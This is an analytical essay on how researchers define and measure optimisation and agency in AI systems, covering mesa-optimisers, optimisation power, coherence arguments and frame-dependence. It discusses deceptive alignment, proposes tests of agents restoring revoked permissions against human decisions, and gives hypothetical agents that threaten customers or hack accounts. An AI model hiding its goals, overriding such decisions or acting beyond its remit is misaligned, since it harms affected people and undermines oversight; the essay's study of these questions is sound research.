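The paper's main concern is that training might produce a mesa-optimiser, its term for a network that runs its own search. No programmer writes such a network's objective. Suppose a developer trains a system to reach the door in a series of mazes, and all the doors happen to be red. The system may end up searching for ways to reach red things. In the training mazes, nobody could distinguish this from searching for ways to reach doors, but in a maze with blue doors and red furniture, the system would head skilfully for the furniture.

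Nobody can yet inspect a large model and reliably find such a search, and we also don't know how much we would learn from finding one. Hubinger and colleagues say they are ultimately worried about a system that pushes consistently towards an unsafe objective. They assume that search is enough to make this likely, but admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

*The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) defines optimisation by where a whole physical system ends up, rather than by its internal mechanism. An optimising system tends to move from a wide range of starting points (the basin of attraction) to a much smaller set of end points (the target set), even if something disturbs it on the way. A team of builders with materials and a blueprint is one example, because if someone removes a wall during the night, the builders put it back the next day. Billiard balls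 also come to rest, but they are not an optimising system because moving one of them changes where they all stop.

Flint also gives the example of a short program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess of 1, calculates the slope of $(x^2-2)^2$ at that point, takes a small step downhill and repeats. If someone overwrites the guess with 3 while the program is running, the next steps correct the error and the final answer is the same. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer after a change like this. The basin does not contain every starting guess, although Flint says that any will do. A guess of −1 leads to minus the square root of two, and with a guess of 100, each step overshoots by more than the last.

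The bottle cap fails this test too, because spilled water does not flow back into the bottle. A ball in a valley passes weakly, since it rolls to the bottom from any side but stops at a barrier. Adding a robot that lifts the ball over barriers makes the system more robust, so optimisation comes in degrees. A tree passes easily, since it can regrow even after someone cuts it down to the base of the trunk. No part of the tree does the optimising while the rest is optimised, and Flint thinks it is often a mistake to look for such a part. A person needs a liver to earn money, but it makes little sense to ask whether the liver is the optimiser. If he is right, there may be no answer to whether an AI agent's agency is in its weights or its scaffold.

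Yudkowsky, in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), looks at the result and asks how rarely chance would have produced one as good. Given a ranking of the possible outcomes, the measure in bits is:

$$\text{optimisation power}=\log_2\frac{\text{number of possible outcomes}}{\text{number at least as good as the one achieved}}$$

The second-best outcome of eight scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least that good. An outcome in the best 1/1024 scores 10 bits. If some outcomes are more likely than others, the score uses the probability of doing at least as well by default, instead of the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good. Suppose an unheated room would end the night at any temperature from 0°C to 32°C with equal probability, and a thermostat brings it to within half a degree of 20°C. That range covers one degree out of 32, so the thermostat scores 5 bits. A chess engine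 that finds the best of thirty legal moves scores about 4.9 bits for that move.

This comparison suggests that bits are a poor guide to how impressive a system is, let alone how dangerous. The score also depends on whose ranking the investigator uses. Any sequence of thirty coin flips scores 30 bits if somebody wanted exactly that sequence. Yudkowsky answers that an observer should attribute a goal only if doing so improves predictions by more bits than it takes to describe the goal.

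Separating the system's contribution from that of its surroundings is harder. In the discussion below Yudkowsky's essay, a reader asked how the measure distinguishes intelligence from wealth, which also lets people achieve unlikely things. The discussion below *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such measures, contains another objection. If one button brings about the best possible world and the button next to it delivers a taco, pressing the first scores vastly more bits, though both are equally easy to press. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* also looks for a way to include how much better one outcome is than another, which a ranking leaves out, but finds no satisfactory one. In one version, adding a terrible outcome to the list changes the result, even if that outcome has no chance of happening.

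### Selection and control

Demski argues in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that people conflate two kinds of process when they talk about optimisers. A selection process can try out many options, learn how good each one is and keep the best. Simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm, works this way, and its bad attempts waste only computing time. A control process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile adjusts its course as signals arrive, and each adjustment limits what it can do next.

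This difference affects how optimisation can be measured. An investigator can inspect the options and scoring rule of a selection process, and so can compare the chosen option with a random one. A missile takes only one path, so the investigator has to imagine the others it might have taken and decide which count as unoptimised. Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation in bits is therefore fairly objective for a search algorithm, but much less so for a deployed AI agent, which takes actions it can't undo, such as sending emails.

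Many powerful systems combine selection and control. A chess program is a control process, because it plays each game once, but it chooses its moves by selection, comparing thousands of positions that never appear on the real board. An AI system that works this way might select well, searching thoroughly for a plan, and still control badly because its model of the world is wrong.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers selection but not pure control. Demski considers this a legitimate choice, but points out that it excludes plants and perhaps guided missiles, which are much more capable than bottle caps. A learned controller that does no search could still steer strongly towards a harmful outcome, though it would be less likely to plan explicitly to behave well until it calculates that a betrayal would succeed. Developers therefore have more reason to look for search if they are worried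 about deliberate deception, but looking only for search could miss other persistent harmful behaviour. Demski doesn't formally define either category, and suggests that they may be two ways of analysing a system more than two kinds of system.

Language models are hard to classify under all of these definitions. *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, a forum exchange, points out that a language model without further training does radically different things after different prompts, whereas AlphaGo always tries to win. By Flint's standard, that makes the raw model a weak optimiser. The same model can look like a much stronger one when it runs in a loop, editing code and rerunning a test whenever the test fails. Search may also happen outside the model. A scaffold that asks for ten solutions and keeps the one that passes the most tests is an optimiser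 in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, even if the model inside it never compares anything.

The table applies the three definitions to the five test cases and the bottle cap. The entries for language models and companies extend the definitions beyond the examples that Hubinger and colleagues, Flint and Yudkowsky discuss.

| System | Searches against an objective | Returns to a target after a disturbance | Gets results that are rare by chance |
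|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle cap | No | No | Yes, if "chance" means water scattered anywhere |
| Thermostat and heater | No | Yes, within the heater's power | Yes, by a few bits |
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes, on the board | Yes, by many bits over a game |
| Model answering one question | Unknown | Little opportunity to do so | Yes, if the user's request sets the ranking |
| Same model in a long loop | Sometimes, in its written reasoning or its scaffold | Often, after a failed step | Yes, with help from its tools and budget |
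| Company | Yes, when managers compare plans | Yes, even after losing staff | Yes, with help from its wealth |

### Distance from an ideal agent

If being an optimiser is a matter of degree, being "closer" to one could mean searching more options, recovering from more disturbances, achieving rarer results or behaving more like some ideal. MEG measures closeness to an ideal for one chosen goal at a time. *Active Inference Agency Formalization, Metrics, and Convergence Assessments* (Kapelko, 2026) proposes a single ideal to compare any system with.

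This ideal combines curiosity and empowerment. A curious agent seeks out situations that its model of the world predicts badly, so that it can improve the model. Empowerment is the amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about what it will sense later. In a corridor with four unlocked doors, each leading to a different room, the choice of door is worth 2 bits of empowerment. If the doors are all locked, or each leads to a room picked at random, it is worth nothing. The full function is:

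$$A=\alpha L_{\text{curiosity}}+\beta L_{\text{empowerment}}+\gamma L_{\text{mesa}}$$

The last term stands for any other goals the system has, and the three Greek letters set how much each term counts. Kapelko describes an agent as a system that minimises $A$. But this agent is supposed to increase empowerment, so $\beta$ would have to be negative, which Kapelko does not specify.

To measure a system's distance from the ideal, the investigator first describes both as reward functions, which assign a number to each step that an agent might take. Two reward functions can look different and still recommend the same behaviour, for example if one pays ten times as much for everything. A method called STARC removes such differences before comparing them:

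$$M(F,A)=m\big(s(R_F),s(R_A)\big),\qquad s(R)=\frac{c(R)}{n(c(R))}$$

$R_F$ is the reward function that fits the system's behaviour, and $R_A$ is the ideal one. The function $c$ removes the parts of a reward that don't affect which behaviour is best, $n$ measures the size of what remains, and $m$ is an ordinary distance.

For example, suppose there is a single choice among three options. The ideal gives them rewards of 0, 10 and 20, and the system's behaviour fits rewards of 2, 4 and 6. Subtracting the average leaves −10, 0 and 10 for the ideal, and −2, 0 and 2 for the system. Dividing each set by its length (the square root of the sum of its squares) turns both into −0.71, 0 and 0.71, so the distance is zero. A system with rewards of 4, 2 and 6, which agrees with the ideal only about the best option, is at a distance of 1. One with rewards of 6, 4 and 2 reverses the order and is at a distance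 of 2, the largest possible.

To apply this to a deployed AI agent, an investigator would need:

1. A reward function that explains the agent's behaviour. Many different ones will fit any limited set of observations, and Kapelko's argument that one exists assumes that the behaviour is optimal for some objective.
2. A list of the possible situations and actions, with the probability that each action leads to each result. This is feasible for a small maze but not for a system with an email account.
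3. Values for $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$, and a decision about what goes into the last term. Different choices produce different ideals.
4. A way to write curiosity as a reward. What surprises an agent depends on what it already believes, so its beliefs would have to be part of each situation.
5. Evidence that systems closer to the ideal cause more harm.

Kapelko reports no experiments and concedes that the definition of an agent has "rather weak formal grounds". The main support for the ideal is a table that matches six instrumental goals to the two drives, placing resource acquisition, for example, under empowerment. Since empowerment already means having more control over what happens, much of the match follows from the definition. Kapelko also argues that agency will probably emerge on its own in large networks. Part of this argument concerns the best approximation of the ideal function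 that a network of a given size could achieve, which doesn't show that training would produce it.

Kapelko also redefines a mesa-optimiser as a system whose behaviour fits a function close to the ideal, while Hubinger and colleagues define the term by the algorithm inside the system. Two systems that behave identically therefore get the same distance under Kapelko's proposal, even if one plans and the other has memorised its responses. If someone could compute the metric, it would measure how much a system behaves like an explorer that keeps its options open. That behaviour may be closer to what people fear than winning at chess is, but the metric wouldn't measure resemblance to optimisers in general.

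### Clean and messy goals

Nobody knows whether a trained network's goals are separate enough from the rest of it to be compared with an ideal. In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness*, Carlsmith describes a cleanly goal-directed system as having a goal in one place and a general engine for pursuing goals in another. Changing the goal redirects the engine without altering its skills. In a messy system, many local habits, impulses and rules of thumb produce behaviour that looks goal-directed, and no clear line separates the system's goals from its knowledge or skills.

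Carlsmith places humans somewhere in the middle. Most people can work out how to do an unfamiliar task on request, which takes something like a general engine. But someone may want a biscuit only when they walk past the jar, and a bond trader may rely on instincts that would fail in another market. In the bond market, those instincts can be faster and better than explicit reasoning. Training should therefore favour explicit reasoning if tasks vary widely, and habits if tasks stay similar and speed matters. Carlsmith expects AI systems around human level, and perhaps somewhat above it, to remain partly messy.

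This affects the argument that a system could hide its real goals by performing well in training. A clean system would use the same machinery to perform well whatever its goal. As a counterexample, Carlsmith imagines two equally able people applying for a job at a factory farm. Fred enjoys the work for its own sake, while Bob loves animals and wants to donate his wages to animal charities. Bob would probably do the job less well, because his compassion affects what he notices and how firmly he handles the animals. An AI system with messy goals might also perform worse when it is only pretending to share its developers' aims. However, Carlsmith notes that spies often do good work for governments they despise.

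Messiness would also make it harder for a small adjustment in training to turn an honest system into a deceptive one, since many habits would have to change together. But it doesn't guarantee safety, since people are messy and some still spend decades seeking power. Messiness does undermine predictions that work out everything a system will do from a single goal.

Flint's idea of retargetability suggests a rough test for the distinction. If a robot is moving a vase, changing a few of the robot's memory cells can give it a new destination, which it will pursue as reliably as the old one. No such small change can redirect a ball in a valley. An AI agent often seems to pass this test, because one new sentence in its prompt can redirect hours of skilled work. But the test covers only goals given in the prompt. Arghal and colleagues found that a language model had a habit of picking up useless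 keys, and there was no obvious setting to change that habit.

### Do capable systems have to become utility maximisers?

According to one argument, the mess will disappear as systems improve, because any system whose choices don't fit a single consistent scale of value is wasting something, and greater capability will remove the waste. The limit is an expected-utility maximiser, which gives each outcome $x$ a number $u(x)$ and chooses the option with the highest average, $\sum_x p(x)\,u(x)$, where $p(x)$ is the probability of that outcome.

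A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern states when an agent's preferences fit this description. They must meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third option into both sides does not reverse a preference.
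- Continuity: some gamble between the best and worst of three options is exactly as good as the middle one.

The usual argument for accepting the conditions is a money pump, a series of trades that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards. Gustafsson (2022) gives a simple example with three options, which applies equally well to an AI agent that buys cloud computing. Suppose the agent prefers provider A to B, B to C, and C to A, and has a contract with A.

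1. A broker offers to replace A with C. The agent prefers C to A, so it accepts.
2. The broker offers to replace C with B. The agent prefers B to C, so it accepts again.
3. The broker offers to replace B with A for £1. The agent prefers A to B by more than £1, so it pays.

The agent is back with provider A and has £1 less. The broker can repeat the trades until the budget runs out. Defenders don't need to assume such brokers are common, because they treat the loss as a sign that the preferences were already defective.

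The money pump works well against circular preferences, but incomplete preferences are a harder case. Suppose an agent cares about speed and privacy but has no fixed rate for trading one against the other. It has no preference between a fast server and a private one, and adding a £1 surcharge to the fast server doesn't change that, although it would rather have the fast server without the surcharge. The agent isn't indifferent between the two servers, because if it were, the surcharge would make it prefer the private one. A broker could move the agent from the fast server to the private one, then back to the fast server with the surcharge. The agent would have no objection to either trade, but it would end up paying £1 more for the server it started with.

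The agent can avoid this by following a rule never to accept something worse than an option it previously gave up. After moving to the private server, it refuses the fast one with the surcharge. The rule never makes it act against its preferences, since it had no preference between those two servers. It still has no single scale for comparing speed and privacy, so it has escaped the pump without becoming a utility maximiser. The rule requires only a record of what the agent turned down, but an AI agent that loses its memory between runs could still be exploited.

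Gustafsson argues in *Money-Pump Arguments* that there are compelling money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but makes a weaker claim for continuity. The book includes a chapter against resolute choice, the policy of sticking to an earlier plan even when one would now choose differently. A defender of completeness might similarly ask why an option that is no longer available should affect what the agent does now. That is a reasonable question about ideal rationality, but for predicting AI systems, it matters more that an agent with incomplete preferences could follow the rule without losing anything.

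In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), Thornley criticises the mathematics that people cite for the prediction. The theorem above shows which preferences fit the utility description, but not that an agent with other preferences will pursue a strategy that is worse than another available one in some way and better in none. Thornley finds the same gap in the other theorems that people usually cite. A follow-up, *Let's look for coherence theorems*, states a general version of the missing claim, that any agent would do strictly better as a utility maximiser, and offers a proof that it is false.

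### When everything maximises something

Another objection is that calling a system a utility maximiser tells us nothing, because, as the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah points out, any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that twitches on the ground. Its utility function could assign 1 to doing exactly what it does and 0 to everything else. Hubinger and colleagues similarly say that a bottle cap perfectly optimises the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. *Defining optimization*, a research wiki page, notes that definitions based on outcomes have the same problem, since someone can always name the actual result as the target.

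The cloud-computing agent that trades in circles can be described in this way too. If it values making those trades in that order, it has got what it wanted for £3 after three rounds. The money pump shows a mistake only if we assume that the agent cares about which contract it ends up with and how much money it has left. The argument therefore assumes that the agent has goals about outcomes, so it can't show that a capable system must have them.

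*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but says it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. AI Impacts usefully describes this connection as a "force" towards goal-directed behaviour. On this view, the coherence argument is about what happens to systems that already care somewhat about outcomes, and it doesn't need a theorem about every possible agent.

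Suppose an AI agent pays £40 to save an hour of computing in one project but declines to pay £10 to save an hour in another. If the hours are equally useful, swapping the two decisions would save the same amount of time for £30 less. A developer who trains the agent on total cost and speed will tend to remove this inconsistency, even without thinking about utility theory. A system that can examine its own work might also remove it. Companies want results, so they have a reason to build systems that face this pressure to be consistent.

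This is the best reply to the objections, and within limits it is probably right. The pressure is strongest on choices that training measures and where mistakes have serious consequences. It may leave other inconsistencies in place, and Carlsmith's point about speed is a reason to expect some habits to survive. It also pushes a system to be consistent about whatever it already pursues, which may be finishing today's task within budget. A system could therefore become extremely consistent and remain as harmless as a chess engine. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* likewise accepts that coherence is logically consistent with any behaviour.

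### Which notion could a safety test use?

Some researchers think that strong optimisation, more than agency, is what would make AI dangerous, but a developer still needs something to measure. Resemblance to a utility maximiser is a poor measure. Every system qualifies unless the investigator limits what the utility function may contain, and the result then depends heavily on which limits they chose. Measuring specific inconsistencies in a system's choices over time may still be useful.

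A score in bits of optimisation power reflects a system's skill and resources as well as its tendencies. If two systems pursue the same goal, the more capable one will usually score higher, so the measure does little to separate optimisation from capability. Detecting internal search would be more informative, particularly for finding planned deception, but researchers can't yet do it reliably in large models, and search is harmless if its objective concerns only a board, as the chess engine's does.

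Flint's notion is the most practical, provided that the investigator chooses the target. Relevant targets include keeping access to an account, or continuing to run after finishing a task. The investigator can take away access, see whether the system regains it, and repeat the test with other obstacles. The test requires no theory of what happens inside the model, and it works for a scaffold or a group of agents as well as for a single model.

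Recovering access also takes skill, so the test should compare how often a system does it unprompted with how often it succeeds when told to. Suppose one system restores a revoked permission in 40 of 50 runs when the investigator tells it to, and in 4 of 50 when it has only an unrelated task. A second system also succeeds in 40 of 50 runs when told to, but restores the permission in 20 of 50 when it has only the unrelated task. The two are equally capable of restoring it, but the second is five times as likely to do so unprompted. Everitt and colleagues also compared what models did with what they could do, but they studied assigned tasks, whereas this test looks for a goal that nobody assigned.

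Such a test would still depend on the investigator's list of targets and obstacles. It could also count harmless persistence as a warning sign, for example if the system restored a permission it needed to finish its work and had no reason to think that someone had removed it on purpose. In some runs, the investigator could tell the system that the removal was deliberate. A system that restores the permission anyway is overriding a human decision, which is much more worrying than repairing what looks like a fault.

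## Why the definitions do not converge

Researchers' definitions classify even a thermostat differently. Orseau and colleagues treat it as a borderline case, Kenton and colleagues deny that it is an agent by itself, and under Flint's definition a thermostat with a heater is an optimising system. Thirty years of work on AI agents has not resolved such disagreements. Researchers may be using one word for several properties, the right answer may depend on choices the observer makes, or agency may have no single correct definition. More than one of these explanations could be true, and they have different consequences for measuring agency.

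### Several properties under one name

Computer scientists were already distinguishing senses of "agent" in the 1990s. In *Intelligent agents* (1995), Wooldridge and Jennings describe a weak notion of agency, in which an agent runs without direct human intervention, communicates with people or other agents, responds in good time to changes around it, and takes the initiative in pursuing goals. They compare such an agent to an ordinary software process, so a program that sorts incoming email could qualify. The strong notion adds capacities that people usually attribute to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. Wooldridge's lecture slides, *Multiagent Systems 2E*, associate the weak notion mainly with people who build software agents and the strong one mainly with AI research. But Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues write in *Active Inference* (2026) that AI researchers inherited the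 weak notion.

More recent accounts treat agency as a matter of degree and divide it into parts. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) lists four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency, particularly in combination. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) instead uses the word "agenticness" for how far a system can "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". *Understanding Artificial Agency*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung, proposes five dimensions that apply to animals as well as machines. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven earlier definitions and settles on four dimensions. *Defining AI Agents*, a September 2026 survey by Lassiter and Bent, uses five dimensions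 to organise the tests that researchers now apply to AI agents.

| Account | Parts of agency |
|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Underspecification (needing no instructions on how to reach a goal), directness of impact, goal-directedness, long-term planning |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goal complexity, environmental complexity, adaptability, independent execution |
| Dung | Goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning, intentionality (acting for reasons) |
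| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity, generality |
| Lassiter and Bent | Environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behaviour, temporal coherence |

The lists overlap, but the same word can mean different things in different rows. Dung's autonomy requires a system to start its own activity, so ChatGPT, which waits for a prompt, lacks it. By that standard, the Claude agents that worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for eleven days might lack it too, because somebody had to start them. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use "autonomy" for the capacity to act without outside direction or control, and would presumably rate the same agents as highly autonomous. Chan and colleagues separate autonomy from agency. They conclude that many factory robots have autonomy without agency, because the robots run without a human operator but affect only the product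 they are making.

Companies that sell AI agents also disagree. Lassiter and Bent quote OpenAI's description of agents as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic describes them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Suppose a program books flights by running the same six steps every time, with a language model filling in the forms. It fits OpenAI's description but not Anthropic's, because the model doesn't choose the steps. A system that chooses its own steps but asks for permission before each one fits Anthropic's description better than OpenAI's.

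Some of the parts also measure skill. For Shavit and colleagues, a system's goal complexity depends on how hard its goals would be for a human and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. A model that gets better at law and programming therefore counts as more agentic, even if its tendencies stay the same. Shavit and colleagues say that agenticness is conceptually distinct from performance on a given task, but their measure would almost certainly rise if a system's skills improved on all tasks. This makes it hard to tell whether agency adds danger at a given level of capability. Directness of impact is easier to separate from skill, because a developer can change it by adding or removing an approval step.

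### How the weights change the ranking

If agency has several parts, a single score for it requires a way of combining them. Suppose an evaluator rates two systems from 0 to 10 on each of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions. One is a research assistant that plans long investigations in many fields, but a person must approve every command. The other is a trading program that buys and sells without approval, but only in one market.

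| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Average with equal weights | Average with 35%, 35%, 15%, 15% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 2 | 3 | 9 | 9 | 5.75 | 4.45 |
| Trading program | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5.25 | 6.55 |

With equal weights, the research assistant is the more agentic system. With more weight on autonomy and efficacy, the trading program is well ahead. To find where the ranking changes, let $w$ be the total weight on autonomy and efficacy, split equally between them, with the rest split equally between the other two:

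$$\text{assistant}=2.5w+9(1-w),\qquad \text{trading program}=8.5w+2(1-w)$$

The two systems' scores are equal when $w=7/13$, or about 0.54. Equal weighting corresponds to 0.5, so a small change in the weight reverses the ranking. The evaluator could also multiply the scores instead of averaging them, reasoning that a system with no effect on the world should score zero however well it plans. The products are 486 for the assistant and 216 for the trading program, so the assistant ranks higher again.

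Averaging also counts each step on a scale equally. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel suggest adapting the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale for driving automation, which runs from level 0, where the human does all the driving, to level 5. Those levels are ordered, but moving from 0 to 1 may not matter as much as moving from 4 to 5.

Dung avoids weights. On his account, one system has more agency than another only if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. If an update raised the trading program's goal complexity from 3 to 5 and changed nothing else, the new version would have more agency under any set of positive weights. But Dung's rule can't rank the trading program against the research assistant. If scores on five dimensions were independent and never tied, the rule would rank only one pair of systems in sixteen. Real scores probably rise together to some extent,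 which would make more pairs comparable.

The problem of weights recurs within each dimension. Lassiter and Bent place both navigation and tool use under environmental interaction. One standard measure of navigation scores each attempt and averages the results. A failed attempt scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. A robot that walks 12.5 metres when 10 would have been enough scores 0.8 for that attempt. If it fails on the next one, its average is 0.4. A measure of tool use awards 1 point for the best use of a tool, deducts 1 for misuse and 0.5 for ignoring a better tool, then divides the total by the number of opportunities. A system that makes the best use of a tool seven times, misuses one once and ignores a better one twice scores 0.5. Neither measure determines how to combine 0.4 and 0.5 into an assessment of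 environmental interaction.

For many purposes, a single overall score for agency is unnecessary. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw up "agentic profiles" for AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, a Waymo driverless car and Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, which show how the systems differ without ranking them. A bank deciding whether to let a program move money will care much more about whether anyone approves the transfers than about whether the program can also write poetry, and a profile gives it the information it needs. But if separate scores are all that anyone needs, agency is just a heading for a list of properties, and a developer who wants to reduce risk has to decide which of them to reduce.

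### Agency relative to a frame

Even with an agreed list, two observers could apply it to the same system and reach different results. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) take four conditions for agency and argue that before checking any of them, an observer must make a choice that the system doesn't determine.

1. **Individuality.** An agent must be separate from its surroundings, so the observer has to draw a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the world depending on what the person is doing with it. In a learning program, the boundary could enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the choice can change which behaviour counts as best.
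2. **Source of action.** An agent must produce its own actions. A bird flaps its wings, whereas a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. To draw this distinction, the observer has to choose which causes and effects to include in the description.
3. **Normativity.** An agent must have a goal. But an observer can attribute some goal to anything, even to a rock that rolls downhill. A reward of zero for every outcome also fits all possible behaviour, since every choice is then equally good. The observer needs a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful.
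4. **Adaptivity.** An agent must adjust what it does in the light of its goal. A fixed rule that gives different answers to different questions is adaptive if any change in output counts. It isn't adaptive if only a change in the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call a set of these four choices a reference frame. They describe their argument as philosophical and leave a mathematical definition and proof for later work. Kenton and colleagues had already accepted part of this claim, noting that the agents their method finds depend on which variables the investigator includes. Rajcic and Søgaard reach a similar conclusion about goals.

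To see how much the frame matters, suppose a company tells an AI agent to reduce its unpaid invoices, and after a week the agent starts threatening customers with legal action without being asked to. If the boundary encloses only the model, its actions are pieces of text and its goal comes from outside, in a prompt. The model has no memory of the week beyond the record in that prompt. Its weights haven't changed, so whether it adapts depends on whether responding differently to a different prompt counts as adapting.

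If the boundary encloses the model and the scaffold, sending an email becomes one of the system's actions. The record of earlier attempts and the persistence are now inside the system too. When polite reminders fail, the system tries something harsher, which counts as adapting by almost any standard. Its goal still comes from outside. If the boundary encloses the company, the goal also comes from inside, because managers chose it. The company can also adapt by replacing the model, which the other two systems can't do. All three descriptions are accurate, but they lead to different views about what to fix.

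The people who build and use an AI system may have reasons to prefer one boundary around the agent over another. Shavit and colleagues distinguish the developer who trains the model, the deployer who builds a system around it and the user who gives that system a goal. In their example, a user asks an assistant to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, the deployer could have required approval for purchases, and the user could have withheld the power to buy things. Each of them can blame the others, and this is easier if the agent is defined narrowly as the part someone else was responsible for.

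Something can be relative and still be measurable, as velocity is. A passenger who walks forwards at 1 metre per second on a train travelling at 30 metres per second has a velocity of 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are correct, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. Some facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same in every frame of reference.

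The comparison with velocity works up to a point. If two evaluators agree on the boundary and the other choices, they can measure the same thing and expect similar results, so frame-dependence doesn't make agency unmeasurable. But no one has a rule for converting results between frames. If a model by itself never repeats a request after a refusal, an evaluator has to run a second test to find out how often it will do so in a scaffold with memory and a week to work. Also, changing the frame changes the value of a velocity but not what velocity means, whereas the choices that Abel and colleagues describe help determine what counts as having a goal.

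Facts that don't depend on the frame are more helpful, such as the fact that the customers received threats, which is true wherever an observer draws the boundary. The choice of frame is also less arbitrary than Abel and colleagues say when someone has a definite purpose. An evaluator who wants to prevent harm has good reason to test everything that will run together in practice, including the tools and the memory. Abel and colleagues suggest that usefulness, in Dennett's sense, could guide the choice. Dung adds that even if we need to look at a system in a particular way to notice its goals, the patterns in its behaviour are objective.

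### Whether agency is a natural kind

Gold is a standard example of a natural kind, a category that reflects how the world is divided and not only what people care about. A chemist who learns that a sample consists of atoms with 79 protons can predict its melting point and density. The category "weed", by contrast, covers plants that gardeners don't want, and knowing that a plant is a weed reveals little about its chemistry. If agency is like gold, better research should eventually produce one definition, but if it is like "weed", definitions will keep varying with people's interests.

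The case for comparing "agency" to "weed" begins with humans. Impulses, habits, emotions and rules of thumb all affect what people do, and "she wanted to get home" is a convenient summary of the result. The summary works well because people are similar enough to predict one another by imagining themselves in the same situation. A language model's behaviour comes from a different mixture, including patterns learned by predicting text and a character acquired in later training, so a summary that works for people may be misleading for the model.

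A sceptic about agency can say that once we know what a system remembers, how far ahead it plans and how it responds to setbacks, there is nothing more to discover about whether it is really an agent. Derek Parfit similarly argued that once we know how someone's body, memories and character continue over time, there is no further fact about whether they are still the same person.

This scepticism has practical consequences. Someone who thinks that an agent is really a perfect utility maximiser will tend to see messier systems as unfinished versions of one, and expect them to become more like it. The gaps in the money-pump arguments are one reason to doubt that expectation. Describing AI systems this way also risks changing them, because they learn from what people write about them. A system trained on thousands of accounts of AI as a single-minded pursuer of goals might become slightly more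 single-minded.

Defenders of the concept can reply that agency doesn't need to be as sharply defined as gold. On a view associated with the philosopher W. V. Quine, a category is legitimate if it is useful in successful science. Biologists, for example, count species while still disagreeing about how to define one. Natural selection is also likely to favour goal pursuit in any animal that can sense its surroundings and move around in them, and companies have commercial reasons to train AI systems towards it, so agency could be a pattern that recurs for understandable reasons, even if its boundaries are blurred. Criticisms of the ideal utility maximiser also mostly don't apply to the looser idea of a system that persistently pursues goals. Dung's account is compatible with either position, since he allows readers to treat his dimensions as a description of what agency is or simply as a tool.

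The defenders are right that a safety measure doesn't have to correspond to a natural kind, but the dispute still affects what we can infer. Knowing that something is gold justifies many predictions at once, and some people use "agent" in the same way when they argue that an AI system will resist being switched off because it plans ahead. If agency is only a loose collection of properties, evidence of one is weak evidence of the others, and each prediction needs its own test.

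Researchers could test whether agency is a useful category for making predictions by scoring many AI systems separately on how far ahead they plan, how few instructions they need, and how long they persist after setbacks. If the three scores tended to rise together, even among systems of similar skill, the category would be useful. Training on long tasks might produce this pattern, since it rewards all three properties. If the scores varied independently, researchers would do better to drop the general term and name the property they mean.

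### Agency as something people ascribe

Some social scientists deny that agency is a property of a system. In *Agents without Agency* (2025), Timaite and Castelle argue that people ascribe agency to one another, and sometimes to machines, in the course of social life. Whether something counts as an agent can therefore change with the observer and the situation. They quote the anthropologist Laura Ahearn: "agency is not a quantity that can be measured". On this view, researchers should ask when people begin to treat AI systems as agents, rather than whether the systems are becoming more agentic.

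Timaite and Castelle analyse agency in terms of flexibility and accountability. Flexibility includes controlling one's behaviour, designing it to achieve something and anticipating how others will react. Accountability includes being open to praise or blame, having a right to act and having duties. All six definitions they examined from 1990s AI research included control and design, but only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any form of accountability. They warn of "agency washing", in which a company avoids liability by attributing a harmful act to its AI agent. They favour licensing instead, and point out that California has both granted and withdrawn permission for driverless cars to operate.

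Chan and colleagues, whom Timaite and Castelle criticise, share the concern about blame but draw the opposite conclusion. They insist that attributing agency to a system leaves responsibility with humans, just as an employer can be liable for negligent hiring. They also argue that if we assume AI systems can't have agency, we will fail to notice when we are handing them our own.

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) helps show what such attributions depend on. Participants in Britain and the United States read a story in which a user gives an AI system an instruction, the system hacks bank accounts, and people lose money. They then rated from 0 to 100 how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses. When the user had told the system to hack the accounts, the average ratings were 82 for the user and 62 for the AI.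 When the user had asked only for money and the AI had chosen to hack, they were 51 for the user and 80 for the AI. The AI's rating hardly changed when it also chose the goal.

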